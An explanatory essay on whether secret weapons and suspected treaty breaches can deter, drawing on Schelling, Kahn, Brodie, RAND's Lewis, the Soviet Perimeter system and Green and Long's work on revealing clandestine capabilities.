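# Secret weapons and deterrence: why a deterrent must be known, and when a suspected treaty breach deters anyway

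## What deterrence requires and what counts as a secret breach

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. States have long tried to deter one another, but the modern theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists tried to work out what would stop the Soviet Union from launching a nuclear attack. Most of that work assumes that each side knows at least roughly what weapons the other has.

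A state that builds a weapon banned by a treaty it has signed has to hide it, and an adversary cannot fear a weapon it has never heard of. But governments often suspect their rivals of cheating long before they can prove it, sometimes when no cheating has taken place, and they plan around the suspicion. Whether a suspected weapon deters them depends on what deterrence requires.

### The requirements of deterrence

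A state can deter by punishment or by denial. Punishment is a threat to hurt the attacker, whatever happens on the battlefield. Denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail, which was the purpose of the Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts in the 1930s. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) treats denial as raising the probability that an attack fails and punishment as increasing the harm the attacker would suffer.

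In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann lists three requirements for either kind of deterrence. The defender must be able to deny gains or impose costs, and there must be some chance, however small, that it would carry out its threat. The attacker must also believe that it will escape the punishment if it holds back. Fuhrmann remarks that scholars often leave this last condition unstated, although the economist Thomas Schelling had put it plainly in 1966, when he wrote that "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only with the unspoken promise not to shoot a man who stops.

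Even with all of this in place, deterrence can fail if the attacker doesn't know the weapon is there. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships used practice depth charges and hand grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. B-59 carried a torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead, about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet crews had loaded it in secret, and the Navy assumed that submarines of this class carried no nuclear weapons. The captain believed he was under attack and meant to ready the torpedo, until a senior officer on board talked him out of it. LaMonica's Air University paper *Invisible Stop Signs* (2021) uses the incident to argue that secrecy removed any deterrent value the torpedo could have had.

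One incident cannot show that the Navy would have held back had it known about the torpedo, since President Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba gave it a reason to force submarines to surface anyway. But the torpedo clearly played no part in the Navy's decision. Deterrence by denial also depends on the enemy knowing about the weapon, since a secret minefield will kill invaders without deterring any of them.

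So the list needs another requirement, that the adversary believe the weapon exists. This issue is most acute for secret weapons. Strategists usually treat it as part of credibility, the degree to which the adversary believes that the defender can and would carry out a threat. For secret weapons, it helps to consider "can" and "would" separately.

### A simple inequality

Write G for what the attacker expects to gain, L for what it would lose if the defender used the weapon, and p for the attacker's belief, between 0 and 1, that the weapon exists and that the defender will use it. The attacker holds back when

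$$p \times L > G$$

Fuhrmann gives the same rule in words: deterrence depends on the cost of attacking, discounted by the probability of incurring it. A threat that is unlikely to be carried out can therefore deter if the cost is high enough.

Suppose that G = 10 and L = 200, in whatever units the attacker cares about. The threshold is 10/200, so any belief above 5% deters. At 10% the expected loss is 20, which exceeds the gain of 10, and the attacker does not attack. At 2% the expected loss is only 4, and it attacks. If the attacker knows nothing about a real weapon, p = 0 and the expected loss is zero, however destructive the weapon is.

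The belief p is the probability the attacker assigns to the weapon existing, multiplied by the probability it assigns to the defender using the weapon if it exists. If the attacker puts the chance of use at 50%, it must be more than 10% sure that the weapon exists to be deterred. If it puts the chance of use at only 4%, its expected loss is 8 even when it is certain that the weapon exists, and it attacks. This is how states with well-known arsenals come to be attacked. Argentina tried to take the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and presumably few people in Buenos Aires expected a nuclear reply over islands so far from London.

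When deterrence fails, it can be hard to tell afterward which of the two factors was low. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when Israel probably had nuclear weapons that it did not acknowledge. LaMonica scores this as a case of very high secrecy and no deterrence. Fuhrmann attributes the failure to the difficulty of making nuclear threats believable, and argues that other countries have treated Israel as a nuclear power for decades. LaMonica's score is based on what the owner tries to conceal, not on what the adversary has found out, so it doesn't show which factor was low. If Egypt already assumed that the bombs existed, an Israeli announcement would have added little to deterrence.

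Assurance can be included in the same calculation. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 3% chance of suffering the loss even if it does nothing, perhaps because it reads the weapon as preparation for an attack. Only the extra risk from attacking can deter it, so the threshold rises from 5% to 8%. Denial lowers the threshold by reducing the expected gain. If the attacker expects a defence to defeat half of all attempts, its expected gain falls to 5. Without that 3% risk, a belief above 2.5% is then enough to deter it.

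Real leaders do not work with explicit numbers like these, and nobody can observe a rival's p, but the inequality still helps show whose belief matters. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) criticized commentators who trusted deterrence because so much about a nuclear war was uncertain. He pointed out that American ignorance about the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter the Soviets. Uncertainty protects a defender only if the attacker is uncertain, and an attacker may have far fewer doubts than the defender imagines because it chooses when to strike and knows its own forces.

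### Two ways for stability to fail

Strategic stability means that no side has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. A balance can meet one of these conditions but not the other.

Wohlstetter distinguished a force that can attack from one that can still hit back after absorbing an attack, and argued that only the second kind deters. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even with ten thousand warheads, the Russians would be mad to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that each of those bombers, even dispersed and sheltered, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack. The chance that at least one of the ten survived would be about one in 100,000. With L = 200, the attacker's expected loss is 0.002 against a gain of 10. The attacker knows about these bombers, but they give it a reason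 to strike first instead of deterring it.

The incentive to race works more slowly. A state that fears falling behind builds more weapons, and its rival builds more in response. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned against any return to nuclear testing because one country's test would risk "reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

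Hidden weapons affect both incentives, and the effect depends as much on the purpose a rival imagines for a weapon as on the weapon itself. A rival that suspects a secret means of destroying its retaliatory forces has a reason to use those forces early, while one that suspects only a larger stockpile than declared has a reason to build more weapons.

### From private knowledge to common knowledge

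People tend to lump together several conditions that lie between total secrecy and open display. One is private knowledge, as in the case of B-59, where the owner knows about the weapon and the adversary does not. Some weapons are kept private by design. A clandestine capability works only, or much better, while the adversary does not understand it, so its owner gives up military value by revealing it.

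Shared suspicion means that other governments think a state probably has the weapon or has broken the treaty, but cannot prove it. In early 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, commander of the coalition against Iraq, feared that Saddam Hussein might already have a nuclear device. According to Fuhrmann, Saddam had none but had ordered a crash programme to get one by that April. Governments can therefore be right to suspect a state of cheating even if it does not yet have the weapon they fear.

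Proof is evidence that would convince a third party with no stake in the quarrel. Verification is the monitoring and judgement by which treaty parties decide whether others comply, and it exists to produce such proof or lay the suspicion to rest. Much of the work is trying to turn suspicion into proof. President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both deny, and in 2026 the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a muffled underground test. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the aim was to get better at spotting the kind of test that China allegedly conducts. Even a proven violation may not show that a state has a weapon. The governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, have found Iran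 in breach of its inspection agreement, but that finding does not establish that Iran has a bomb.

Common knowledge is a fact that each side knows, knows the other knows, and so on. India and Pakistan made their nuclear weapons common knowledge in May 1998, when both tested them. Israel stops just short of this. Under its policy of opacity, it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though others widely believe it does.

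The inequality depends only on the attacker's belief, so deterrence can work without common knowledge. But the lack of common knowledge can still cause dangerous misunderstandings. In 1962, Washington had told the Soviet government how its ships would signal to submarines, but the captain of B-59 mistook the signal for an attack, and the Navy did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

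### Breaches, and the treaties at issue

A covert violation, or secret breach, is a forbidden weapon or activity that a treaty party hides from the others. A suspected breach is one that the others assume or think likely but cannot prove, whether or not it is real. A state can reveal an ordinary secret weapon whenever deterrence seems worth the loss of surprise, but it cannot reveal a forbidden one without admitting the breach.

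Some states follow the rules while remaining close to having a weapon. Japan belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits inspectors, yet the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 that it could build a crude bomb within a year. Having that ability does not violate the treaty. The worry is breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a usable forbidden arsenal, which would take less time if some of the work had already been done in secret.

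Four agreements supply most of the cases:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire them and the recognised nuclear powers to help them do so. It is in force but under strain. The 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In November Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported, and a senior member said that parliament would quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided on one (Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) carried the remark).
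- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It is in force and has no inspectorate. A working group that has compliance and verification on its agenda will report to a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, a blog of the Nuclear Threat Initiative.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. It has never entered into force, although 179 states have ratified it, because it needs every one of 44 listed states. The United States and China have not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2026) describes an informal ban that most of the world observes anyway; only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century.
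- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to make, test or deploy ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew. Russia then announced a moratorium of its own on deploying such missiles and dropped it in 2025, as Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reported.

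Whether a secret weapon or test counts as a breach depends partly on the state's treaty obligations. A hidden Chinese nuclear test would violate a treaty that China has signed but that does not yet bind it. Israel never joined the NPT, so its arsenal does not breach that treaty, however secretive Israel is about it.

### Four positions

Writers on secret weapons disagree about what a hidden or half-hidden arsenal accomplishes. Some argue that a weapon deters only if the adversary knows about it. In their view, the owner has to deliberately raise p through tests, parades or announcements, and a secret deterrent is a blunder like the one Stanley Kubrick mocked in his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*.

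Others answer that doubt is enough. If a 5% chance that a weapon exists would deter an attacker, the attacker can think there is very probably no weapon and still stay away. Deterrence by doubt is deterrence that rests on the adversary's uncertainty about whether a weapon exists.

In arms control, this becomes the claim that a suspected breach can make a treaty more stable. A party that thinks its rival may have secretly kept some weapons has less to gain from attacking or racing to rearm than if it knew the rival was defenceless.

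The opposing view is that a suspected breach is dangerous, because the party that suspects it may start cheating too or launch a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Some formal work tends to support this view. The game theorists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori found that uncertainty about military capabilities generally makes war more likely, though Sartori told LaMonica that their models leave out how disclosure helps an enemy to counter a weapon. Suspicion can raise p above 5% and also raise the attacker's estimate of what it will suffer by waiting. These last two positions disagree largely over which rises faster.

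## The case that a deterrent must be known to the adversary

### The doomsday machine

A weapon cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know it exists. The political scientist Dan Lindley (2009) makes this point about *Dr. Strangelove* in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, where he writes, "No threats made, no fear created." In the film, a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and the President brings the Soviet ambassador into the war room to help stop them. The ambassador reveals that his country has a device that will detect a nuclear attack and automatically destroy all life on the surface of the earth. The Premier, who loves surprises, was waiting to announce it at the party congress on Monday, so nobody else in the room has heard of it. Strangelove, the President's adviser, protests that the whole point of the machine "is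 lost" if its owners "keep it a secret".

Kubrick knew the strategists he was mocking. In 1960 Thomas Schelling praised *Red Alert*, the novel behind the film, in his essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. Kubrick read the essay and went with the novelist to see Schelling, according to the blog post *Zero-Sum Foolery 2 of 4*. The machine in the film parodies an idea from the 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage describing it as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

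Kahn imagined a $10 billion device, perhaps thousands of feet underground, that could kill everyone on earth. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Barring coding errors, this seemed to Kahn the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack, because no Soviet leader could hope to escape the consequences. He then imagined a version that would also prevent lesser offences, in which Washington would write a criminal code for the Soviets, tell them about it, and program the computer to blow up the world if they broke it.

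Kahn did not want anyone to build a doomsday machine. He expected that the Soviets would hurry to build their own, that each side would race to publish its code first, and that each code would probably begin by forbidding the other side to have a doomsday machine. Above all, if deterrence failed even once, the machine would kill too many people and no one could intervene. Hudson Institute notes on the book list six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. His own objection was mainly about control. The Soviets in Kubrick's film also fail on persuasiveness, because the people they wanted to deter had never heard of their machine.

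With the earlier numbers, G = 10 and L = 200, the film is the worst case. The attacker believes there is no machine, so p = 0, and it attacks expecting to gain 10. But the machine is certain to go off, so the attacker loses 200 and ends up at −190. The defender suffers the attack and, in the film, also dies from its own retaliation. Had the attacker known about the machine, it would have compared a gain of 10 with a certain loss of 200 and not attacked, leaving both sides at zero. Secrecy gives the owner nothing here, because the machine would work just as well if everyone knew about it.

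If the President in the film had known about the doomsday machine, he would have had an excellent reason to cancel Plan R, which let a lower-ranking commander order nuclear retaliation if an attack cut off Washington. He had approved the plan to make American threats more believable, and the general could send the bombers only because of it. Announcing the machine could therefore have prevented the attack, even though the general is mad and might not have been deterred himself.

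### Threats that do not arrive

Schelling worked out the general argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines a society where the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first such offer wins the bargain, because the other party can only take it or leave it. If the parties bargain by letter, however, a promise binds its author at signing, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives and may by then have signed an incompatible promise. Neither can back down, so there is no sale. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine is similarly already active, but the Premier plans to wait until Monday to announce it.

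Schelling concluded that "both the threat and the commitment have to be communicated". One of his examples is a sign on some trucks warning that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock. The lock would keep a thief out of the cargo without the sign, but the sign protects the driver, because a thief who didn't know the driver couldn't open the lock might point a gun at him and demand that he do so.

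The adversary must also understand and believe the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recalls British and American diplomats in the early 1950s trying to tell Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, what would happen to his country if he remained obstinate. They apparently could not tell whether he understood them. Schelling also cites a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks past the London police with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that he is safe because the police believe he would use the explosives, and that merely having them would not protect him.

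Most of Schelling's examples are about whether a state would carry out its threat. Soviet leaders knew the United States had missiles and doubted only whether it would fire them to save France. The argument applies at least as strongly to a weapon's existence, since deterrence depends on the adversary believing both that the weapon exists and that the state would use it. Deterrence arguably suffers more when the adversary doesn't believe the weapon exists, because an adversary that doubts only a government's resolve knows what to worry about and may reconsider during a crisis.

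### Why an announcement is not enough

Announcing a secret weapon may not deter an adversary, who may not believe the announcement. When the ambassador in the film reveals the doomsday machine, the American General Turgidson calls it "an obvious commie trick". His suspicion is reasonable, because a state without a doomsday machine would gain just as much from claiming to have one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a signal is worth. Let b be the attacker's belief that the weapon exists, before any signal. Let q be the chance that a state without the weapon would send the same signal. If a state that has the weapon always sends it, the attacker's new belief is

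$$b' = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)\,q}$$

Suppose the attacker is sure the weapon would be used if it existed, so b equals p and the threshold is 5%, and suppose b starts at 4%. If every state without the weapon would also claim to have it, then q = 1, the claim leaves the belief at 4%, and the attacker attacks. Now suppose the owner holds a military parade, and only one in five states without the weapon could fake one convincingly. The belief rises to about 17%, which is enough to deter. A nuclear test is very hard to fake, so q is close to zero and the belief rises to nearly 100%.

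The starting value of b matters too. If the owner has kept the secret so well that b is only 0.5%, the same parade raises it to about 2.5%, and the attacker still attacks. A government that has hidden a weapon very well therefore needs stronger proof when it decides to reveal it.

A signal is persuasive if a state without the weapon could not send it, or would find it too expensive. Parades are only moderately good evidence by this standard. Soviet parades from 1965 featured the GR-1, an enormous missile that never entered service. Tests are much better, and the evidence can be especially strong when the rival discovers it for itself. The world learned of the first Soviet atomic explosion, in 1949, from President Truman. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953), Bernard Brodie, one of the first American nuclear strategists, judged that the Soviets lost none of the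 impact by not announcing it themselves.

A state can also make its deterrent known by letting an expert inspect it. In January 2004, North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a jar of plutonium and told him that he had seen their deterrent. Hecker answered that a deterrent also required the ability to build a working device and fit it to a missile or aircraft, and that he had seen no evidence of either. His willingness to say so made him a credible witness for the North Koreans.

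### What is worth showing

Brodie found that governments hid almost nothing about their weapons for most of the nineteenth century. The London weekly *Engineering* printed cross-sections of new guns and the results of armour-piercing trials, and Krupp, the German steel firm, invited artillery experts from all the main powers to watch its tests. Secrecy was becoming normal by 1906, when Britain built the battleship *Dreadnought* under security restrictions.

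The mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that the French army adopted in 1869, is only an apparent exception. Some writers say France invented and developed it in the utmost secrecy, but Brodie traced the design to a Belgian, Montigny, whose guns Prussian staff officers had already inspected in Brussels. He surmised that France was instead hiding the fact that it was making the gun in large numbers at Meudon and meant to rely on it heavily in the war everyone expected. On his account, Prussia knew that the weapon existed, but not the facts that could have changed its estimate of what a war would cost.

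This is weak evidence about deterrence, because France itself declared war in July 1870, although Bismarck had done a good deal to provoke it. It is better evidence that a weapon can be known in one respect and secret in another. The Austrians, by contrast, had all the information they needed about the needle-gun, a Prussian rifle that a soldier could load lying down. They saw it at work in 1864, when they were fighting alongside the Prussians against Denmark, but they drew the wrong conclusion and failed to adopt it or adjust to it. In 1866 the Prussians beat them with it at Sadowa.

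Brodie advised that a weapon the enemy could quickly counter should normally stay hidden, however effective it is, because it loses its advantage once shown. He thought Britain was right to hide its search radar before the Battle of Britain and Germany right to hide its magnetic mine in 1939, since neither would have impressed the other side enough to prevent a war. Weapons such as the atomic bomb or the long-range rocket, which greatly increase a state's power and are hard to counter, are much better suited to demonstration.

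He also argued that the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. Once a rival knows that much, further disclosure does little harm unless it includes technical details. This is awkward for deterrence, because the fact the owner most needs to convey is often its most valuable secret.

In 1982 the US Air Force's director of plans asked RAND whether the United States could strengthen deterrence by revealing secret weapons. Kevin Lewis answered in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* (1989), which starts from Strangelove's complaint: "Truly hidden capabilities cannot deter enemy actions." The United States increasingly relied on secret programmes, including stealth aircraft, to offset larger Soviet forces. The better it kept those secrets, the more likely the Soviets were to overrate their chances in a war.

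Despite this, Lewis doubted that revealing a weapon in the middle of a crisis would do much good. To work, the weapon would have to be a complete surprise, alarm political leaders as well as technicians, and affect them predictably. He thought the atomic bomb was probably the only modern weapon that met these conditions, and he wasn't sure that even it did.

To explain why, he imagined that Britain had secretly borrowed a few atomic bombs from the United States before the Munich agreement of 1938. In this scenario, the British hint at secret weapons, but Hitler doubts them and invades Czechoslovakia and Poland anyway. Explaining nuclear physics to German scientists would not prove that Britain had a bomb. Showing them the solution to a design problem would be more convincing, but might help them build their own. A test explosion somewhere remote could fail, and even a successful one would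 not prove that British bombers could get through to a target. Eventually the British planners consider bombing a German target, which would start the war they hoped to prevent. Even if Hitler backed down, Germany would begin building its own bomb.

Lewis admits that a story like this settles nothing by itself. His British planners look for a demonstration that leaves Hitler in no doubt, which is more than the inequality requires. Hitler's belief only has to be above the threshold, and the threshold may be low for a weapon that can destroy a city. Lewis's stronger argument is that states usually get into crises for political reasons, which a new weapon doesn't remove. An adversary that thinks it must act may conclude that it should act before the weapon is ready in numbers.

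Lewis saw more promise in occasional revelations in peacetime. After a few surprises, Soviet planners might wonder what else they had missed, and their leaders might trust the planners' estimates less. He warned against making these revelations routine, because the Soviets would come to see the Americans as habitual schemers and discount whatever they showed. Ideally, the Soviets would believe they had found the information by accident.

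### The machine Moscow did not announce

The Soviet Union eventually built a system that resembled Strangelove's machine, called Perimeter and often known as the Dead Hand, and kept it secret. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, then described it in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, published in the New York Times in October 1993.

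By Blair's account, the Soviet general staff would activate the system in a crisis by sending part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles to a radio station near Moscow. If the station's instruments lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, they would assemble a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to special rockets. Those rockets would launch themselves and fly over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below would fire without any action by their local crews. A small team at the station had to carry out some mechanical procedures, but the rest was automatic.

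The Soviets tested Perimeter on 13 November 1984. A rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. Perimeter went on duty in early 1985. By the time Blair's article appeared, the system had been running for more than eight years and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Even then, it remained little known. In 2009 Wired magazine ran a long article about the system, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the article "a public unveiling" in *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009). Former senior officials of the State Department and the White House told Wired that they had never heard of Perimeter.

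Specialists disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, finds its workings strikingly similar to those of the machine in the film. Pavel Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, denies that it had any automatic response. In his view it is a communications system that uses rockets to carry launch orders when other links have failed, and the Soviet Union never built a true doomsday machine. He reproduces a 1985 memo in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's military industry department, complains about the neglect of a proposal for fully automated retaliation. Belyakov adds in parentheses that the adversary should be notified of it, so at least one powerful Soviet official understood Strangelove's point that a deterrent must be known to the adversary.

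The dispute matters less for deterrence than it may seem, because on either account an American planner who knew about Perimeter would have had less reason to hope that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Moscow gave up that benefit by keeping the system secret.

One explanation for the silence is that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders rather than the adversary. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, and another Russian, Alexander Zheleznyakov, both described this purpose to Wired, in a passage that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who sees what may be incoming missiles on a radar screen has minutes to decide, and the fear of losing the ability to retaliate pushes him to launch at once. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he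 can wait to see whether the warning is false.

If that is right, Perimeter is not a counterexample to the claim, because it was supposed to change the behaviour of people in Moscow, and they knew about it. But it does show that a weapon hidden from the adversary can still make a first strike less likely, by making its owner less likely to react hastily. This explanation deserves some caution, since it comes from people looking back after two decades or more and reflects well on the system's designers. The secrecy may also have had more ordinary reasons. The system depended on a radio station and a limited number of rockets, and an announcement would have encouraged the Americans to look for them. The Soviet military also kept most things secret as a matter of course.

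### The violator's dilemma

A state that breaks a treaty faces a harder version of the same choice. If it hides the weapon, its rival's p stays near zero and the weapon deters nobody. If it shows the weapon, it gives other governments the proof they need to justify sanctions and perhaps an attack. The weapon may also lose military value once it is no longer secret, and Green and Long argue in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) that a clandestine capability may lose all of it.

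Suppose a violator expects an attack to do it 100 units of damage, and showing its weapon would certainly prevent the attack but bring sanctions that do 30 units of damage. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of attack, showing the weapon prevents an expected 10 units of damage but causes 30, so it keeps the weapon secret. It benefits from showing the weapon only if it thinks the chance of attack is above 30%. By then it is probably in a serious crisis, which is when Lewis expected revelations to work worst.

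A treaty violator can't easily avoid exposure by telling only its rival. The rival can dismiss a private claim made without evidence, as Turgidson did, and can pass any evidence on to everyone else. Signals that convince a sceptical enemy tend to convince sceptical neutrals too. A nuclear test is the clearest case, since seismic stations around the world would record it. The violator can instead leave the treaty and then show what it has, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But then it loses the protection of seeming to comply, and it may face dangerous years before it has anything to show.

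People who hold this view conclude that secret cheating is useful for fighting wars and for insurance, but not for deterrence. A hidden stockpile can surprise an enemy in battle, or protect a state that expects others to cheat or the treaty to collapse. Lewis's reasons for keeping a weapon covert fit this view well. An owner may be saving it for a moment when it could be decisive, or avoiding a diplomatic scandal, as with biological weapons. He also describes how Germany discovered the first nerve agents in the late 1930s and hid them, fearing that other powers would take an announcement as a threat and use chemical weapons first.

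If hidden weapons are useless for deterrence, a government that catches a rival hiding them in breach of a treaty has reason to think the rival was planning to use them, or at least to keep that option open. The rival may insist that it only wanted to deter an attack, but the natural response is to ask why it kept them secret.

Secrets leak and rivals guess, which is the obvious objection to the argument that a deterrent must be known. The Soviets knew about the atomic bomb through their own channels before Hiroshima. But some secrets hold. Brodie lists several, including an oxygen-fuelled torpedo that Japan began work on in 1922 and the Americans knew nothing about until well into the Pacific war. A state that expects cheating may suspect a secret weapon without a leak, but its guesses can be wrong. Lewis recalls that in the 1950s American intelligence noticed the Soviets moving a scientist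 from a prison camp to a leading laboratory, and inferred from his speciality that they were ahead in building a nuclear-powered bomber. He was working on long-range missiles. In 2003 the United States went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have.

Guesses can also be right. In 1989, four years before Blair's article, Lewis listed the most dramatic secret weapons that the United States might one day reveal, including a means of killing much of the Soviet leadership whatever precautions it took. He added that the Soviets had probably already dealt with that threat by arranging for others to take over command. Perimeter had been on duty since 1985.

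## How states reveal part of a secret weapon

Many real secret weapons, unlike Kubrick's doomsday machine, become less effective once an enemy knows about them. If a country's engineers learn that an enemy can break into the software that controls their missiles, they can fix the flaw so that the enemy can no longer use it. A new tank still works after the other side has learned about it. The weapons that disclosure can undermine include some forms of cyber attack, electronic warfare and stealth (the techniques that make an aircraft hard for radar to detect), according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Clandestine Capabilities and Deterrence in World Politics* (2016).

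Green and Long illustrate the problem with alleged American efforts to stop North Korean missiles before launch by hacking and jamming. Silence or an unproven claim would do little to deter North Korea. But if Washington proves the claim by disabling a missile, the North Koreans will know to look for a weakness and may repair it. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage", but this does not settle which secrets to reveal and which to conceal.

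### When a secret is worth spending

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a long peacetime rivalry can make it worthwhile for a state to reveal some of its military secrets, even though the incentive to hide them is strong. Scholars used to assume that states would nearly always conceal such secrets. The political scientist James Fearon had argued in 1995 that hidden strength helps to cause wars, because two governments that each know only their own secrets can both expect to win.

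In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an episode of International Security's podcast, Long explained why a state is more likely to gain something lasting by revealing a secret weapon in peacetime than in a crisis. In a major war, the state uses the weapon. In a crisis, it can reveal the weapon to make the rival back down, but the rival can then repair the weakness and resume the dispute two years later. Unless the state gets something lasting in return, such as a settled border, it has given up its secret for a short delay. In peacetime, a rival that learns it is behind may change what it builds for decades.

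Lewis had also doubted that revelations in a crisis would achieve much, though his reason was that a new weapon doesn't remove the political causes of the quarrel. Jensen, however, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three reasons a state might reveal a secret weapon in a crisis: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. These can be good reasons even if the effect lasts only a few months, because a government that expects to be invaded next week will not worry much about its position in two years.

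According to Green and Long, whether the political gain from revealing a capability is worth the military loss depends on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary can respond. A state that has five ways to find an enemy's radar can more easily risk losing one. An adversary may fix a software flaw in an afternoon, but a navy that learns its submarines are too noisy may have to design new ones.

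A simple formula shows how the two combine. Let V be the political gain from revealing the weapon and W its military worth while it stays secret. Let u be the share of that worth that the owner's other weapons could not replace, and r the share that the rival's countermeasures would destroy before the owner needed it. The owner should reveal the weapon when

$$V > u \times r \times W$$

Suppose that V = 20 and W = 100, that u is 0.9 for a unique weapon and 0.3 for one with substitutes, and that r is 0.9 against a quick rival and 0.2 against a slow one. The expected military losses are then:

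| | Rival can fix the weakness quickly | Rival needs years to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | 81: conceal | 18: reveal, but only just |
| Owner has substitutes | 27: conceal, but only just | 6: reveal |

Two of the four answers are easy. A unique and fragile weapon should stay what Long called the "deepest, darkest secret". An owner can freely reveal a replaceable weapon if the rival is slow. The other two answers depend on estimates that nobody can make precisely. For example, if the owner of the unique weapon thinks r is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the loss rises from 18 to 22.5 and the owner should keep the weapon secret. Long called these two combinations "more mixed", and he regards the two variables as a good start, not a complete list.

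### Hunting submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In the 1960s these submarines were noisy, and their missiles' short range forced them to patrol fairly close to the United States, where the US Navy could follow them. American officials saw this tracking as a nearly unique source of warning, since the submarines' movements might show that Moscow was preparing for a major war. They also thought the Soviets could make their submarines quieter fairly easily if they found out about the tracking. Both u and r were therefore high, and the Navy guarded the secret closely.

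The secret got out anyway through John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist. He began selling secrets to the Soviets in the late 1960s, and his spy ring lasted until his arrest in 1985. The Soviets learned from the ring how vulnerable their submarines were. They built missiles with a much longer range and began to keep the submarines in "bastions", waters near home that Soviet ships and aircraft could protect. Long says this was hugely expensive, but it also deprived the Americans of much of their ability to track the submarines, and they needed years to recover some of it.

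The Soviets did not always fix a weakness as soon as they learned of it. In 1978, about a decade after Walker began spying for them, USS Batfish followed a Soviet missile submarine of the older Yankee class for 44 days and 8,870 nautical miles, according to the Submarine Force Museum. The Soviet crew repeatedly gave away their position by using active sonar, which sends out sound, and by coming up to periscope depth twice a day.

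In the 1980s American admirals began to talk openly, including in testimony to Congress, about hunting Soviet missile submarines. Admiral James Watkins, the Chief of Naval Operations, said that the Soviets would probably keep these submarines under the ice as a strategic reserve. The U.S. Naval Institute's *No Bastions Bear Round 2* (1985), which reports the remark, argues that the United States must deny them that option. According to Long, officials had become confident that the Soviets would have great trouble building quiet submarines no matter how much they were told. A former policymaker told him and Green that the aim was to show the Soviets that the "mountain" of American military industry was too high to climb.

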